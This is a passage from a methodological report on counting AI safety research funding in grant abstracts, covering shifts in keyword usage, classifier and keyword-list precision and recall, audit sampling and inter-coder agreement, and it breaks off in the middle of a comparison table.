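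The trend at NSF has since reversed. *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001*, an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, reports that "women" appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of NSF abstracts in 2025, down from over 2 per cent in 1990. The analyst who produced the figures warned that applicants might have changed their language while doing the same research.

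### Wording and subject in economics papers

*Science under Threat* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) looked for the same effect in 28,081 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. Agencies can't edit these papers, so any change in wording came from the authors or their universities. It compared American universities that depend heavily on federal research money with those that depend on it less, before and after the press reported a list of flagged words in early 2025.

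The share of papers using a flagged word in the context of gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points at the more dependent universities, relative to the others. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 5 per cent of the time if nothing had really changed, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

A plain keyword search of the abstracts did not show this fall, because economists also write about "equity" in companies, "bias" in statistics and a "race" between competitors. The fall appeared only after a language model sorted the words by context.

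In one test of whether authors had changed their subject or just their wording, the study used a language model to judge whether gender, race or the environment was each paper's main research question. About half of the fall came from papers where it was, which suggests that authors changed more than passing mentions. But the fall was not statistically significant in either group of papers alone.

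Second, the model classified each abstract by subject without access to the word list. Use of the flagged environmental words fell by about one percentage point at the more dependent universities, relative to the others, while the share of papers about the environment hardly changed. This fits the explanation that authors kept the subject but avoided the words, though only 44 papers from those universities used such words in their environmental sense after 2024. The same comparison was inconclusive for gender and race, because 85 per cent of papers on those subjects used a flagged word.

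An analyst could apply the second test to AI safety by counting awards once with keywords and once with a language model that judges each project's aims. If only the keyword count fell, changed wording would be the more likely explanation. The test would fail if applicants also rewrote their stated aims, as happened in many of the NIH summaries.

### New research and new terms

Nobody seems to have published how often the terms "trustworthy", "responsible", "alignment", "red teaming" and "AI security" appear in grant abstracts each year, but the data are available. *Identifying Information Technology Research Trends through Text Mining of NSF Awards* (2025) used 50,780 abstracts from NSF's computing directorate, dating from 1985 to 2024. A short script could count the five terms in those abstracts by year.

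Research papers give some idea of how quickly the language changes. *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) compares samples of computer science papers from 2014–2017 and 2019–2023. In data that Wagner calls preliminary, "adversarial" became 114 per cent more frequent, "autonomous" 79 per cent and "generative adversarial" 139 per cent. The last phrase usually refers to a method of generating images in which two neural networks compete, and it often has nothing to do with safety. A list containing "adversarial" would therefore have picked up more false hits along with more safety research.

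Some evidence shows when terms related to "trustworthy" and "responsible" became prominent. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025) analysed 2,006 studies of trust and ethics in language models and generative AI, and found that "responsible AI" emerged as a theme in 2023–2024 and "trustworthiness" in 2025. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a literature review, found that researchers often use "responsible", "ethical" and "trustworthy" AI interchangeably, so one term could replace another without any change in the research.

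The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and applicants may also switch to "AI security". But searching for that term would also return projects on protection from hackers.

Taking the words from policy documents doesn't solve the problem. Toney-Wails and colleagues (2024) found that "accountability" was among the most frequent trustworthy AI terms in policy documents but the least used in research papers. CSET's *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* reports that "reliability" and "robustness" were the most common terms in papers, and suggests that this is partly because AI researchers routinely measure both. A count of these words could therefore rise simply because AI research of every kind grew.

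A keyword list written in 2020 would probably include "robustness" and "verification", but not "jailbreak", meaning a prompt that gets a language model to ignore its safety rules. It might also lack "red teaming", which has since become one of the larger safety topics at machine-learning conferences. A list written in 2026 would include these terms but could miss older projects on "dependable" or "fault-tolerant" systems. It would also wrongly match some early awards, because in older AI research "alignment" often meant matching words between a sentence and its translation, and a "red team" was usually a group testing the defences of a computer network.

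This example assumes 60 safety awards in both years and ignores false hits.

| Count | 2018 | 2026 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 60 | 60 | None |
| List from 2020, with recall of 75%, then 40% | 45 | 24 | Down 47% |
| List from 2026, with recall of 35%, then 80% | 21 | 48 | Up 129% |

Combining the lists would reduce the misses but include the false hits from both. The analyst could limit the false hits by giving ambiguous terms a start date. For example, "alignment" could count on its own from 2020 onward, but in earlier years only if "human values" or "human preferences" appeared with it.

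Hand coding is less sensitive to changes in safety terms, but coders usually depend on a search to find the AI awards first. The search by the Federation of American Scientists did not include "language model", and this omission would matter much more for awards made since ChatGPT's release.

### Words that language models favour

Applicants may also change their wording unintentionally when they use a language model to draft or polish their abstracts. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, counted how often 68 words and phrases that language models tend to overuse appeared in 221,425 funded abstracts from late 2017 to mid-2026.

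| Funder | Per 100,000 words before ChatGPT | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 274.7 | 417.1 | 51.9% |
| NIH | 266.6 | 339.3 | 27.3% |
| UK Research and Innovation | 224.1 | 344.3 | 53.6% |

The abstracts' length, number of sentences and average sentence length stayed almost the same, so the increase came from the choice of words. At NSF, computing was among the areas with the largest increases, so this probably affects AI awards more than most.

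The change in a single abstract is modest, about two extra words or phrases per five 300-word abstracts at NSF. It may also be temporary, since the rates at NSF and UK Research and Innovation have fallen well below their 2024–2025 peaks. Naser can't tell whether the rates fell because applicants now use language models less, newer models write differently, or the latest data are incomplete.

The study did not examine safety terms separately, but even a small effect on them could matter because safety awards are rare. Suppose a language model helped write a quarter of the abstracts for 940 AI awards unrelated to safety, and added "robust" or "trustworthy" to a tenth of those abstracts. That would create about 24 false hits, compared with 60 genuine safety awards.

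To measure the effect, an analyst could take a few hundred NSF abstracts from before ChatGPT, ask several language models to polish them, and count the safety words before and after. NSF encourages applicants to disclose their use of generative AI, as *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) notes. If the agency published those disclosures with each award, analysts could test the effect more directly by comparing the abstracts of applicants who disclosed using AI with those of applicants who didn't, although some applicants would surely not admit to using it.

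### Keeping the years comparable

The simplest protection is to save a dated copy of the database, perhaps every three months, and compare the text of each award between copies. NIH's public record keeps neither the earlier text nor the date of an edit, so Xie and colleagues could trace the changes only because older summaries and project lists had survived. Snapshots can show that safety terms disappeared from an award's text after it was funded, but not whether the research changed. They also can't reveal self-censorship in new applications, which have no earlier version to compare.

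Revising the word list for each period catches more new research terms, but the revision can look like a change in funding. Statisticians have the same problem when they update the basket of goods in a price index, and they solve it by measuring one period with both baskets. Suppose the old list tags 50 awards in 2022, and the new one tags 60 in 2022 and 72 in 2023. Comparing 50 with 72 suggests growth of 44 per cent, but the new list alone shows 20 per cent. Even this figure is reliable only if the new list works equally well in both years.

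Human coders' standards can also change over time, and a new version of a language model can apply different standards from the old one. To check for this, an analyst can keep a fixed set of hand-coded awards and have it recoded each year, mixed in with new awards so that the coders don't recognise it. If they find 18 safety awards among the same 300 awards one year and 27 the next, the standard has changed. But the fixed set contains no new vocabulary, so it can't show whether the method is missing new topics.

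To check whether the method still works when the wording of grants changes, the analyst needs to test it on the newest awards. If the test examples are a random selection from many years, good results on the older awards can hide poor results on the latest. It is better to train the classifier on earlier years, test it on the most recent one, and then add that year's awards to the training set.

Finding enough safety awards in a single year is hard. If 6 per cent of AI awards are about safety, reading 300 at random yields about 18. A classifier that finds 14 of them has a measured recall of 78 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 55 to 91 per cent. A test of this size would detect a collapse in recall but could easily miss a fall of ten percentage points, which would be enough to distort the trend.

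## The same awards under different word lists and definitions

The same awards and abstracts can produce very different safety totals, depending on the rule for choosing awards. The Federation of American Scientists published enough detail about its sample of NSF computing awards to allow a rough recount under several rules. The last column multiplies each share by the $344.00 million of AI spending that NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists for the computing directorate in fiscal year 2021.

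| Awards counted | Share of AI money | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four directions, even as a secondary or tertiary aim | 18% | $62 million |
| Any of the four as the main aim | 10 to 15% | $34 to $52 million |
| Main aim, without privacy | 10% | $34 million |
| Main aim, robustness and safety only | 6% | $21 million |

The highest figure is three times the lowest, although all come from one reading of the same 500 abstracts. The third row adds the averages for robustness, interpretability and fairness, and is the closest to ETO's definition, which mostly excludes privacy. If 12 per cent of the money went to awards with a main aim in one of the four directions, the other 6 per cent in the first row went to awards with only a lesser aim in them. Counting half of that 6 per cent would bring the total to 15 per cent.

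A narrower definition could lower the figure much further. In *Whose Safety?*, a narrower definition reduced the set of safety papers to 27 per cent of its original size. If NSF's robustness and interpretability awards shrank by the same proportion, their combined share would fall from 8 per cent to about 2 per cent, or $7 million. This is only a guess, since it applies a result for papers to grants.

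Leaving out privacy also changes the trend, because privacy grew the most. Given that growth, the total and the other three directions can't both have stayed level. The table shows the two simplest possibilities in round numbers.

| | With privacy, 2018 to 2022 | Without privacy, 2018 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| The other three stayed level | 10% to 15% | 10% to 10% |
| The total stayed level | 12% to 12% | 12% to 7% |

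In the first case, the share grows by half if privacy awards are included and doesn't grow if they are excluded. In the second, it stays the same with privacy awards and falls by about 40 per cent without them. The yearly samples are too small to show which case is closer to the truth for the whole directorate. An analyst could settle the question for the sample itself by matching the awards in the federation's spreadsheet to their amounts and adding them up by year, with and without privacy.

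### Four searches of the same papers

No one seems to have published a comparison of several tagging methods on one set of grants. The best comparisons use research papers, and they look for AI in general, not AI safety. Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, tried four methods on CSET's collection of about 72 million publications from 2010 onwards:

- The keyword search used 104 English terms and 35 Chinese ones.
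- The "fields of study" method compared each text with descriptions of scientific fields, and counted a paper if AI or machine learning was among its three closest subfields.
- The classifier learned from papers on a large preprint server, where authors choose subject labels and volunteer editors check them.
- The cluster method grouped papers that cite one another, and counted every paper in a group if most of the group appeared to be about AI.

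| Method | Papers tagged | Found by no other method | Precision | Recall | Recall at AI conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 2,489,773 | 28% | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Fields of study | 2,719,355 | 22% | 80% | 64% | 44% |
| Classifier | 2,711,210 | 23% | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Clusters | 1,733,379 | 10% | 89% | 72% | 76% |

The fields of study and the classifier gave totals within 0.3 per cent of each other, yet only 56 per cent of the papers on either list were also on the other. Together, the four methods tagged about five million papers, but only 595,000 of these, or 12 per cent, were tagged by all four.

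Some conclusions depended on the method much more than others. Authors at American institutions appeared on 13 or 14 per cent of the papers whichever method the team used, but the figure for Chinese institutions ranged from 35 per cent with clusters to 44 per cent with keywords. An analyst who ranks universities by safety funding should therefore check the ranking with a second method.

The classifier did best, but it had an advantage in the precision and first recall columns. Although the team tested it on papers it had not seen, the labels came from the same preprint server as its training examples. The clusters aren't independent evidence either, because the team chose them partly with an earlier version of the classifier.

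The last column counts every paper at 13 leading conferences as AI, which is too broad. For example, one of the classifier's supposed misses is a study of Silk Road, an online black market. Two others are more worrying for a safety count because they deal with privacy in data mining and correcting biased samples. An analyst who filters for AI first would lose papers like these before searching for safety work.

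The keyword list would probably do worse on grants. It includes "active learning", which in AI means letting a program select the examples that people label. In education the phrase means teaching that gets students to take part, and NSF funds a lot of research on teaching.

### High precision with very different totals

*An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification* (Lu, Tang and Zhou, 2023) compared three methods on 4,000 hand-labelled articles, half of them about AI. The first used the AI category in the Web of Science database. The second added Liu and colleagues' word list, described earlier. The third, the ensemble, combined keywords and subject categories with a language model trained on the labelled titles and abstracts. The last column, calculated from the published precision and recall, shows how many articles each method would tag if 2,000 were truly about AI.

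| Method | Precision | Recall | Articles tagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database category | 93.4% | 32.5% | 696 |
| Liu and colleagues' list | 98.0% | 66.9% | 1,365 |
| Ensemble | 91.5% | 97.3% | 2,127 |

More than 90 per cent of the articles on each of the three lists are correctly tagged, so someone who read only those articles would approve of all three methods. But the longest list is three times as long as the shortest. The gap was even wider on the full collection, where the category tagged 192,067 articles and the ensemble tagged about 1.04 million.

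The comparison favours the ensemble because it learned what the labellers counted as AI from other articles in the same set, while Liu and colleagues worked from their own definition. All 4,000 articles came from a broad initial search, so the recall figures exclude any AI articles that search missed. Grants don't have Web of Science categories, so the result for the language model alone, which used only titles and abstracts, is a better guide for them. That model had a precision of 92.8 per cent and a recall of 89.6 per cent.

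### Why safety totals vary more than AI totals

People who define AI differently still tend to choose the same papers. Lu and colleagues labelled a small set under several definitions and found agreement of about 0.9, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Safety is harder to define. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* calls trustworthy AI research "poorly defined, even compared to other emerging research topics".

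Two CSET studies produced very different totals. For *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, CSET searched 2,324,124 AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 terms, most of them from the US standards agency's guidance on AI risks, and found at least one term in 322,209 papers (14 per cent). For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) searched an earlier version of the same collection for citation clusters with safety terms, read samples of the papers and kept eight clusters. These held 15,197 papers, less than 1 per cent of AI research. The first total is 21 times the second, whereas the highest of the four AI totals was only 1.6 times the lowest.

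Part of the gap comes from the definitions. Toner and Acharya covered only robustness, interpretability and reward learning (methods for learning what people want a system to do). They acknowledge that many relevant papers are probably in other clusters. They were unsure whether their definition covered research on robots that copy human demonstrations, but they included it. Dropping the cluster where most of that research appears would cut their total by 15 per cent.

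Ambiguous words explain much of the rest. The *Inigo Montoya* paper examined the titles and abstracts of the 50 most-cited papers from 2021 for each term.

| Term | Papers using it for the trustworthiness of AI | Examples of other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The vast majority | None given |
| Resilience | Two-thirds | Supply chains; the health of pigs |
| Reliability | More than half | Tunnel-boring machines |
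| Safety | About half | Checking that workers wear helmets |
| Security | About a third | Cybersecurity; food supplies |
| Bias | About a third | Numerical settings inside a neural network |

The most-cited papers may not be typical, and the paper's summary describes the two uses of "bias" as evenly split. But all of these papers had already passed CSET's test for AI, so requiring an AI term as well as a safety term doesn't solve the problem. Many projects use AI to make something else safer.

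Only 12 per cent of the 322,209 papers contained more than one of the 13 safety terms, so requiring at least two would reduce the count to about 39,000, or 1.7 per cent of AI papers.

In *Who Cares About Trust?*, Toney and Probasco (2023) found "reliability" in AI papers from 15,103 research clusters and "safety" in 9,120, compared with 1,802 for "explainability" and 958 for "fairness". A word used in so many fields is usually general research vocabulary. An analyst could run the same check on grants by counting the NSF programmes in which each term appears.

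A keyword list can be too broad and still miss an important subject. Toney and Probasco selected 18 clusters in which at least a quarter of the papers contained one of the 13 terms. The clusters' topics include attacks on AI systems, explainability, privacy and fairness, but no cluster seems to be about reward learning. Toner and Acharya had found three clusters on that subject, with 4,039 papers in total. A grant search with the same 13 terms would probably miss a lot of alignment research.

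A word list drawn from policy documents would be different again. Toney-Wails and colleagues found six terms that appeared consistently in documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. None of these is among the three most common terms in the research papers.

Policymakers and researchers can also mean different things by "explainability". Australia's principles call for explanations that users, lawyers and the public can follow. A grant for tools that help engineers inspect a model would count as explainability research, but it might do little for a person whose loan application a computer has rejected.

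### Separate literatures on safety and ethics

ETO's definition of AI safety includes fairness research, but many researchers treat safety and ethics as separate fields. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers. The ethics papers came from two conferences, and the safety papers came from an earlier review and from selected laboratories and researchers.

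The two groups of papers use noticeably different words. The ethics papers contain more about injustice, racial disparity, participation and recourse (a way to challenge a decision). The safety papers contain more about catastrophic risks, backdoor attacks and unlearning (removing knowledge or abilities from a trained model). An analyst could use these words to extend a word list to cover more ethics or more safety work.

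Words that distinguish AI safety papers from AI ethics papers don't necessarily distinguish safety from the rest of AI. "Reinforcement learning", a method of training by trial and error, is much more typical of the safety papers than of the ethics papers, but in a grant database it would also match projects that teach a robot to walk or a program to play chess.

The two fields also overlap substantially. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both study unexplained decisions, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Safety papers have also become more like ethics papers over time, though this may be partly because AI writing tools make papers sound similar. The boundary is probably even less clear in grants, because the safety collection left out work on particular applications, such as power grids.

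### Removing one term at a time

An analyst can see which words a total depends on by removing each term in turn and running the search again. If *T* is the total with the full list and *T*₋ₜ is the total without term *t*, then:

amount that depends on *t* = *T* − *T*₋ₜ

Removing a term from the list drops an award only if no other term matches it. In an invented example, a search with five terms finds eight awards worth $8.6 million.

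| Award | Matching terms | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| A. Defending image classifiers against attack | robust, adversarial example | $600,000 |
| B. Explaining a model's medical diagnoses | explainable | $500,000 |
| C. Learning from human feedback | alignment | $400,000 |
| D. Reliable control of household robots | safety, robust | $700,000 |
| E. A centre that uses AI to prevent building accidents | safety | $5,000,000 |
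| F. Forecasting storms with machine learning | robust | $300,000 |
| G. Forecasting crop yields with machine learning | robust | $500,000 |
| H. Testing whether explanations can be fooled | explainable, adversarial example | $600,000 |

Removing each term has these effects:

| Term removed | Awards lost | Money lost | Share of total money |
|---|---|---|---|
| safety | 1 (E) | $5,000,000 | 58% |
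| robust | 2 (F, G) | $800,000 | 9% |
| explainable | 1 (B) | $500,000 | 6% |
| alignment | 1 (C) | $400,000 | 5% |
| adversarial example | 0 | $0 | 0% |

"Robust" has the largest effect on the number of awards, but "safety" has by far the largest effect on the money. More than half the total comes from a single award about safety on building sites. If the analyst reads the awards that depend on one term and rejects E, F and G, the total falls to $2.8 million, less than a third of the original. These awards are worth reading first because they were included on the basis of only one term.

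The term "adversarial example" has a zero even though both awards it matches are relevant, because each award also contains another term. Removing one term at a time can hide the importance of overlapping terms, so it helps to remove them in pairs as well. Removing both "robust" and "adversarial example" would also lose award A, which the search still finds when only one of them is missing.

The analyst should repeat the test for each year, since a term may have little effect on the overall total and still produce most of the growth. The test measures how much the results depend on each term, not how accurate they are, and it can't reveal relevant awards that none of the terms match. To find those, the analyst can add candidate terms one at a time and read a sample of the new awards.

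### Acronyms, word stems and exact phrases

Small differences in how a program matches words can matter as much as the choice of terms. A program that looks for the letters "AI" anywhere in a text will find them in "train", "explain" and "email", and will tag nearly every abstract. Matching only whole words prevents this, but "AI" can still stand for avian influenza. Lu and colleagues included "ann", for artificial neural network, in their broad initial search. In a grant database that ignores capitals, "ann" would also match any abstract that mentions Ann Arbor, the home of the University of Michigan. Their later keyword pattern used longer phrases and a few whole-word acronyms, such as "CNN" for convolutional neural network.

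The length of a word stem, the part before the asterisk, also affects which awards a search finds. Toner and Acharya used "interpretab\*", which finds "interpretable" and "interpretability" but not the very common "interpretation". Shortening it to "interpret\*" would bring in any award that mentions interpreting data. "Explainab\*" avoids the ordinary verb "explain" but also misses "explaining" and "explanations".

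A search for "explainab\*" alone would miss *"Why Should I Trust You?": Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, one of the best-known papers on explaining AI. Toney and Probasco found that it had the most citations within their 18 clusters. They list "interpretable" and "trust" as its matching terms, but not "explainable".

Searching for exact phrases usually raises precision and lowers recall. "AI alignment" avoids other scientific uses of "alignment", but misses "alignment of language models" and "aligning AI with human values". Some exact phrases are still ambiguous. Toner and Acharya's list includes "error correction", which may be why their first search returned a cluster on spelling correction. The phrase would also match NSF awards for research on quantum computers.

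Because these details have large effects, analysts should publish the exact query as well as the list of terms. Toney-Wails and colleagues omit "privacy" from their printed list of terms, while the earlier CSET paper includes it, yet both report 322,209 papers. The omission is presumably a misprint, and anyone who copied the list would get a lower total. CSET avoided most of this problem by putting its full query online.

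## Measuring a tagger's errors against hand coding

To find out how many of the tagged awards are really about safety and how many safety awards the search missed, people have to read a sample of awards and compare their decisions with the tags. This audit gives estimates of precision and recall and lets the analyst correct the total. Publishing the exact query lets other people repeat the search, but it doesn't measure the search's errors.

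The analyst should draw random samples from the tagged and untagged awards separately, then mix them and hide the tags from the people coding them. Two people should code at least part of the sample independently, using the same written definition. The awards have to come from the database the analyst wants to describe, because precision falls as safety awards become rarer. The sample should also exclude awards used to build the word list or classifier, because the method will nearly always do better on those.

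### An audit of 10,000 awards

A tagger here means any word list, classifier or language model. Suppose one tags 800 of 10,000 AI awards, and readers check 200 of the tagged awards and 400 of the untagged ones.

| Group | Awards | Read | Judged to be safety | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 800 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 480 |
| Not tagged | 9,200 | 400 | 4 (1%) | 92 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | | 572 |

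The tagger counted 800 awards, but 320 of these were false hits, and it missed another 92. The corrected total is therefore 572, so the tagger's count was 40 per cent too high. Its precision is 60 per cent (480 ÷ 800), and its recall is about 84 per cent (480 ÷ 572).

The corrected total is still uncertain. The Wilson formula used earlier for the federation's sample gives 95 per cent intervals of about 425 to 532 for true hits and about 36 to 234 for missed awards. If the estimate of 480 true hits is right, recall could be anywhere from 67 to 93 per cent. Combining the two intervals puts the total between roughly 490 and 720.

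### Why recall costs more to measure

The readers checked twice as many untagged awards as tagged ones, yet the interval for the untagged group is almost twice as wide. Each safety award they found in the untagged group represents 23 awards in the database, compared with 4 in the tagged group. If they had found five safety awards instead of four, the estimate of missed awards would have risen from 92 to 115. Even if they had found none, the upper limit for missed awards would be about 88.

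Finding 50 safety awards in the tagged group requires reading about 83 abstracts, which takes about four hours at three minutes each. Finding 50 in the untagged group requires reading about 5,000, which takes about 250 hours. This is probably the main reason so many studies report precision but not recall.

Lawyers sometimes avoid the problem by reading every document. In *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms*, Gronvall, Keeling and colleagues (2019) used a legal case in which attorneys had reviewed more than eight million documents for confidential legal advice. The attorneys' labels allowed the researchers to calculate the recall of a list of over 5,500 search terms directly. Nobody is likely to pay for such a thorough review of grants.

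Coders can read fewer abstracts for the same precision by sampling more heavily from the near misses, which are awards that the tagger almost selected. A near miss might contain only one safety term when the rule requires two, or have a classifier score just below the cut-off. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,200 untagged awards are near misses, and these contain 80 of the 92 missed safety awards. Reading 200 near misses and 200 of the other 8,200 awards would reduce the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true number, from 46 awards to 29. A plain random sample would need almost 1,000 abstracts to do as well.

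The analyst then has to weight the two groups differently. Each safety award found among the near misses stands for 5 awards, and each one found among the rest stands for 41. If the readers find 16 safety awards among the near misses and none among the rest, the estimate is 80. Treating the 400 as one random sample would give 368, more than four times as many.

The other 8,200 awards still need some reading. With no safety awards in a sample of 200, the upper limit for the whole group is about 155, so an analyst can't assume that there are none. A second tagging method can help the analyst choose which awards to read. In a separate legal matter, Gronvall's team used a predictive model to find more than 100 confidential documents that a carefully checked keyword list had missed. The list lacked the name of one law firm. An analyst using keywords could start with the untagged awards that a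 classifier rates most likely to be about safety.

### Correcting the total in dollars

The correction works the same way in dollars, except that each award is weighted by its amount. The readers checked a quarter of the tagged group, so if the 120 safety awards in that sample are worth $66 million, the whole group contains about $264 million of safety funding. If the four awards from the untagged sample are worth $300,000, $400,000, $500,000 and $600,000, they total $1.8 million, and multiplying by 23 gives about $41 million of missed funding. The corrected total is then about $305 million, and recall in dollars is 86 per cent.

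If the $600,000 award were instead a $20 million research centre, the estimate of missed funding would rise to $488 million, because the calculation would add 22 more centres like it. However, a random sample of 400 would include the centre only about 4 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the estimate would include nothing for it.

Reading every large award and sampling the rest, as suggested for the federation's study, avoids both errors. If 60 of the untagged awards are worth more than $5 million, one person can read them all in about three hours. The centre's $20 million is then counted only once. If a sample of 400 from the remaining 9,140 awards contains the three smaller safety awards, they add about $27 million to the estimate. This brings estimated missed funding to $47 million and the estimated total to $311 million.

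The centre is worth as much as 50 awards of $400,000, so a tagger that misses it can have high recall by number of awards and still miss much of the money. Large tagged awards also need a full reading.

### When two readers disagree

So far we have assumed that the readers' decisions are correct. To test that assumption, two people can read the same awards and compare their decisions. Here is an example with 100 AI awards.

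| | Reader B: safety | Reader B: not safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: safety | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Reader A: not safety | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 92 awards, which sounds excellent, but most of those are awards that neither would consider calling safety. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

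Here *p*ₒ is the share on which they agree, 0.92. The agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.1 × 0.1 for "safety" plus 0.9 × 0.9 for "not safety", or 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.56. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Researchers commonly call a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6 moderate, 0.6 to 0.8 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. *Intrinsic group behaviour* (2017), a study of pedestrians, uses these labels but acknowledges that they have no sound mathematical basis. Agreement between its coders varied with the question, with a kappa of at least 0.94 for the pedestrians' gender but between 0.64 and 0.73 for their relationship to each other.

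Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If half of the 100 awards were about safety, 92 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.84. *After the Award* (2026) used two rounds of coding on ten programmes offering academics access to advanced AI. The rounds matched on eight programmes for one question and seven for another, but kappa was lower for the first question (0.41) than for the second (0.56). For a question where every answer was the same, kappa was undefined because the formula divides by zero. An audit should therefore publish the full table of answers along with kappa.

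When readers disagree, a tagger's precision and recall also depend on whose coding it is tested against. A tagger that reproduced Reader A's decisions exactly would have 100 per cent precision and recall when tested against A. The same tags could score 60 per cent on both measures when tested against Reader B, even if B had made no mistakes. The two readers might disagree about whether research on controlling robots is AI safety.

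The tagger's score therefore measures how well it follows hand coding done under a stated definition. ETO's *How we define AI safety* accepts that there is "room for reasonable disagreement" about its boundaries. Discussion can correct simple mistakes, such as a sentence that one reader overlooked, but it can't show that the definition is right. It would help to publish both a strict total and a generous one, which in the example would be the 6 awards that both readers chose and the 14 that at least one reader chose.

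### Agreement in real grant texts

The best-documented figures come from reviews of grant applications, not award abstracts. Okasa, de León and colleagues (2024), in *A Supervised Machine Learning Approach for Assessing Grant Peer Review Reports*, studied reviews written for the Swiss National Science Foundation. They developed their coding rules over eleven rounds and ended up with 3,000 sentences, each read by three of four coders, who decided whether it belonged to each of twelve categories.

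All three coders agreed on about 80 per cent of sentences on average. Agreement was lowest, at 64 per cent, on whether a sentence was about the proposal itself, and highest, at 98 per cent, on whether it described the applicant with numbers, such as a count of publications. These figures are not corrected for chance. Only 1.6 per cent of sentences described the applicant with numbers, so three people assigning that label at random, at that rate, would all agree about 95 per cent of the time. For the proposal category, which covered 41 per cent of sentences, they would all agree 27 per cent of the time. A rough correction like kappa's turns 64 and 98 per cent into about 0.50 and 0.58, so the difference in agreement was small after allowing for chance.

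The coders found it hardest to decide whether a reviewer had given a reason for praise or criticism. They rated this 7.25 out of 10 for difficulty, compared with 1.75 for spotting comments on an applicant's track record. The classifier also did worst on this category, and it generally did worse on categories the coders found harder. Deciding whether a project's main aim is AI safety is probably closer to the harder task, because it also requires judging what a writer meant.

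Dropping the awards that readers disagree about would make the tagger look better than it is, because those awards are usually the difficult ones. Okasa and colleagues kept disputed sentences and labeled them with the majority's answer. When they trained the classifier only on sentences with full agreement and tested it on both disputed and undisputed sentences, it did not do significantly better overall.

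*Semi-automated extraction of research topics and trends from NCI funding* (2023) reports kappa for US cancer research grants in the radiological sciences. Two reviewers sorted 100 grants into topics that software had created, and kappa between them was 0.68 with 15 topics and 0.71 with 60. Reviewers also checked the software's sorting of 400 grants, and kappa between the software and the reviewers was 0.53 with 15 topics and 0.71 with 60. With 60 topics, the software agreed with reviewers about as well as they agreed with each other.

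Agreement seems to be lower on AI safety than on cancer research, which is easier to sort by topic. The two labels matched for 75 per cent of the papers that ETO had labelled twice. If 31 per cent of these papers were about safety, as estimated for ETO's test set, kappa would be about 0.42.

### Known safety awards as a recall test

A quicker way to test recall is to check how many known safety awards the tagger finds. The NSF programme Safe Learning-Enabled Systems is the obvious source of these awards, since reviewers judged its projects against a call for safety research. A title search for "safe\*" finds all eleven of its announced projects but misses Niekum's award on human preferences and the Cornell award on alignment.

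Programme awards are easier to find because applicants tend to repeat the wording of the call. The analyst should remove the programme name from each record before the test, or the search could match the name alone.

Removing the titles makes the test harder. NSF's announcement also has a short summary of each project, and two of the eleven summaries contain no form of "safe". One describes stress-testing the software of self-driving vehicles, and the other describes a system that adapts to unexpected changes and obstacles. A third contains "safe" only in the word "fail-safes". The summaries suggest how a safety project might read when its title doesn't identify it as one, though they are not the award abstracts.

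Eleven projects is also a very small sample. Even if a tagger found all eleven, the 95 per cent interval for its recall would run from 74 to 100 per cent, and would apply only to awards like these. The announcement lists 18 university shares across the eleven projects, which NSF may have recorded as separate awards. Counting them as 18 tests would make the interval look narrower without adding projects. Many of the projects concern robots, vehicles or other autonomous systems, so they barely test whether a tagger can find research on interpretability or human preferences.

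The test is still worth running because a tagger that misses three of the eleven has a serious problem. But one that finds all eleven may still miss most of the safety research in general programmes, so a list drawn from those programmes would be a better test. People who know a field can supply one. For example, a reader of *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, a tally of papers, commented that, for the period it covered, the tally had missed about half of Google DeepMind's research on the internal computations of models.

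### Recall from papers with existing labels

Gao and Wang (2023) used existing labels on a larger scale in *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research*. They searched scientific papers for two- and three-word AI phrases to find work on AI in general, not AI safety. To measure precision, they read 100 of the papers they had identified as AI and found 17 false hits, for a precision of about 0.83.

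To estimate recall, they took 100 papers with one of four AI subject labels from a large preprint server and checked how many their method covered. They did not read papers that the search had left out. The method missed 12 of the 100, which implies a recall of 0.88, but they report about 0.87. They may have divided the 83 true hits in the first sample by the sum of those hits and the 12 misses in the second. Mixing samples this way makes little difference here, but it can be very misleading. In the audit of 10,000 awards, it would give a recall of 97 per cent (120 divided by 124) instead of 84.

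The two samples also contain different kinds of papers. Of the 83 true hits in the first, 69 applied AI to other problems. The second contains only papers with an AI subject label, and these papers are likely to use standard AI terms. A medical paper that uses AI but lacks the label may well be harder to find, so the method's recall for applied work is unknown. Testing a safety tagger only on awards from safety programmes would have the same weakness.

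### What each study checked

The table compares the checks behind the main cases, including *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the tracker that used a language model to classify 55,794 conference papers. "Unclear" means it is uncertain whether the study made or reported the check.

| Case | Records people read | Readers | Precision | Recall | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
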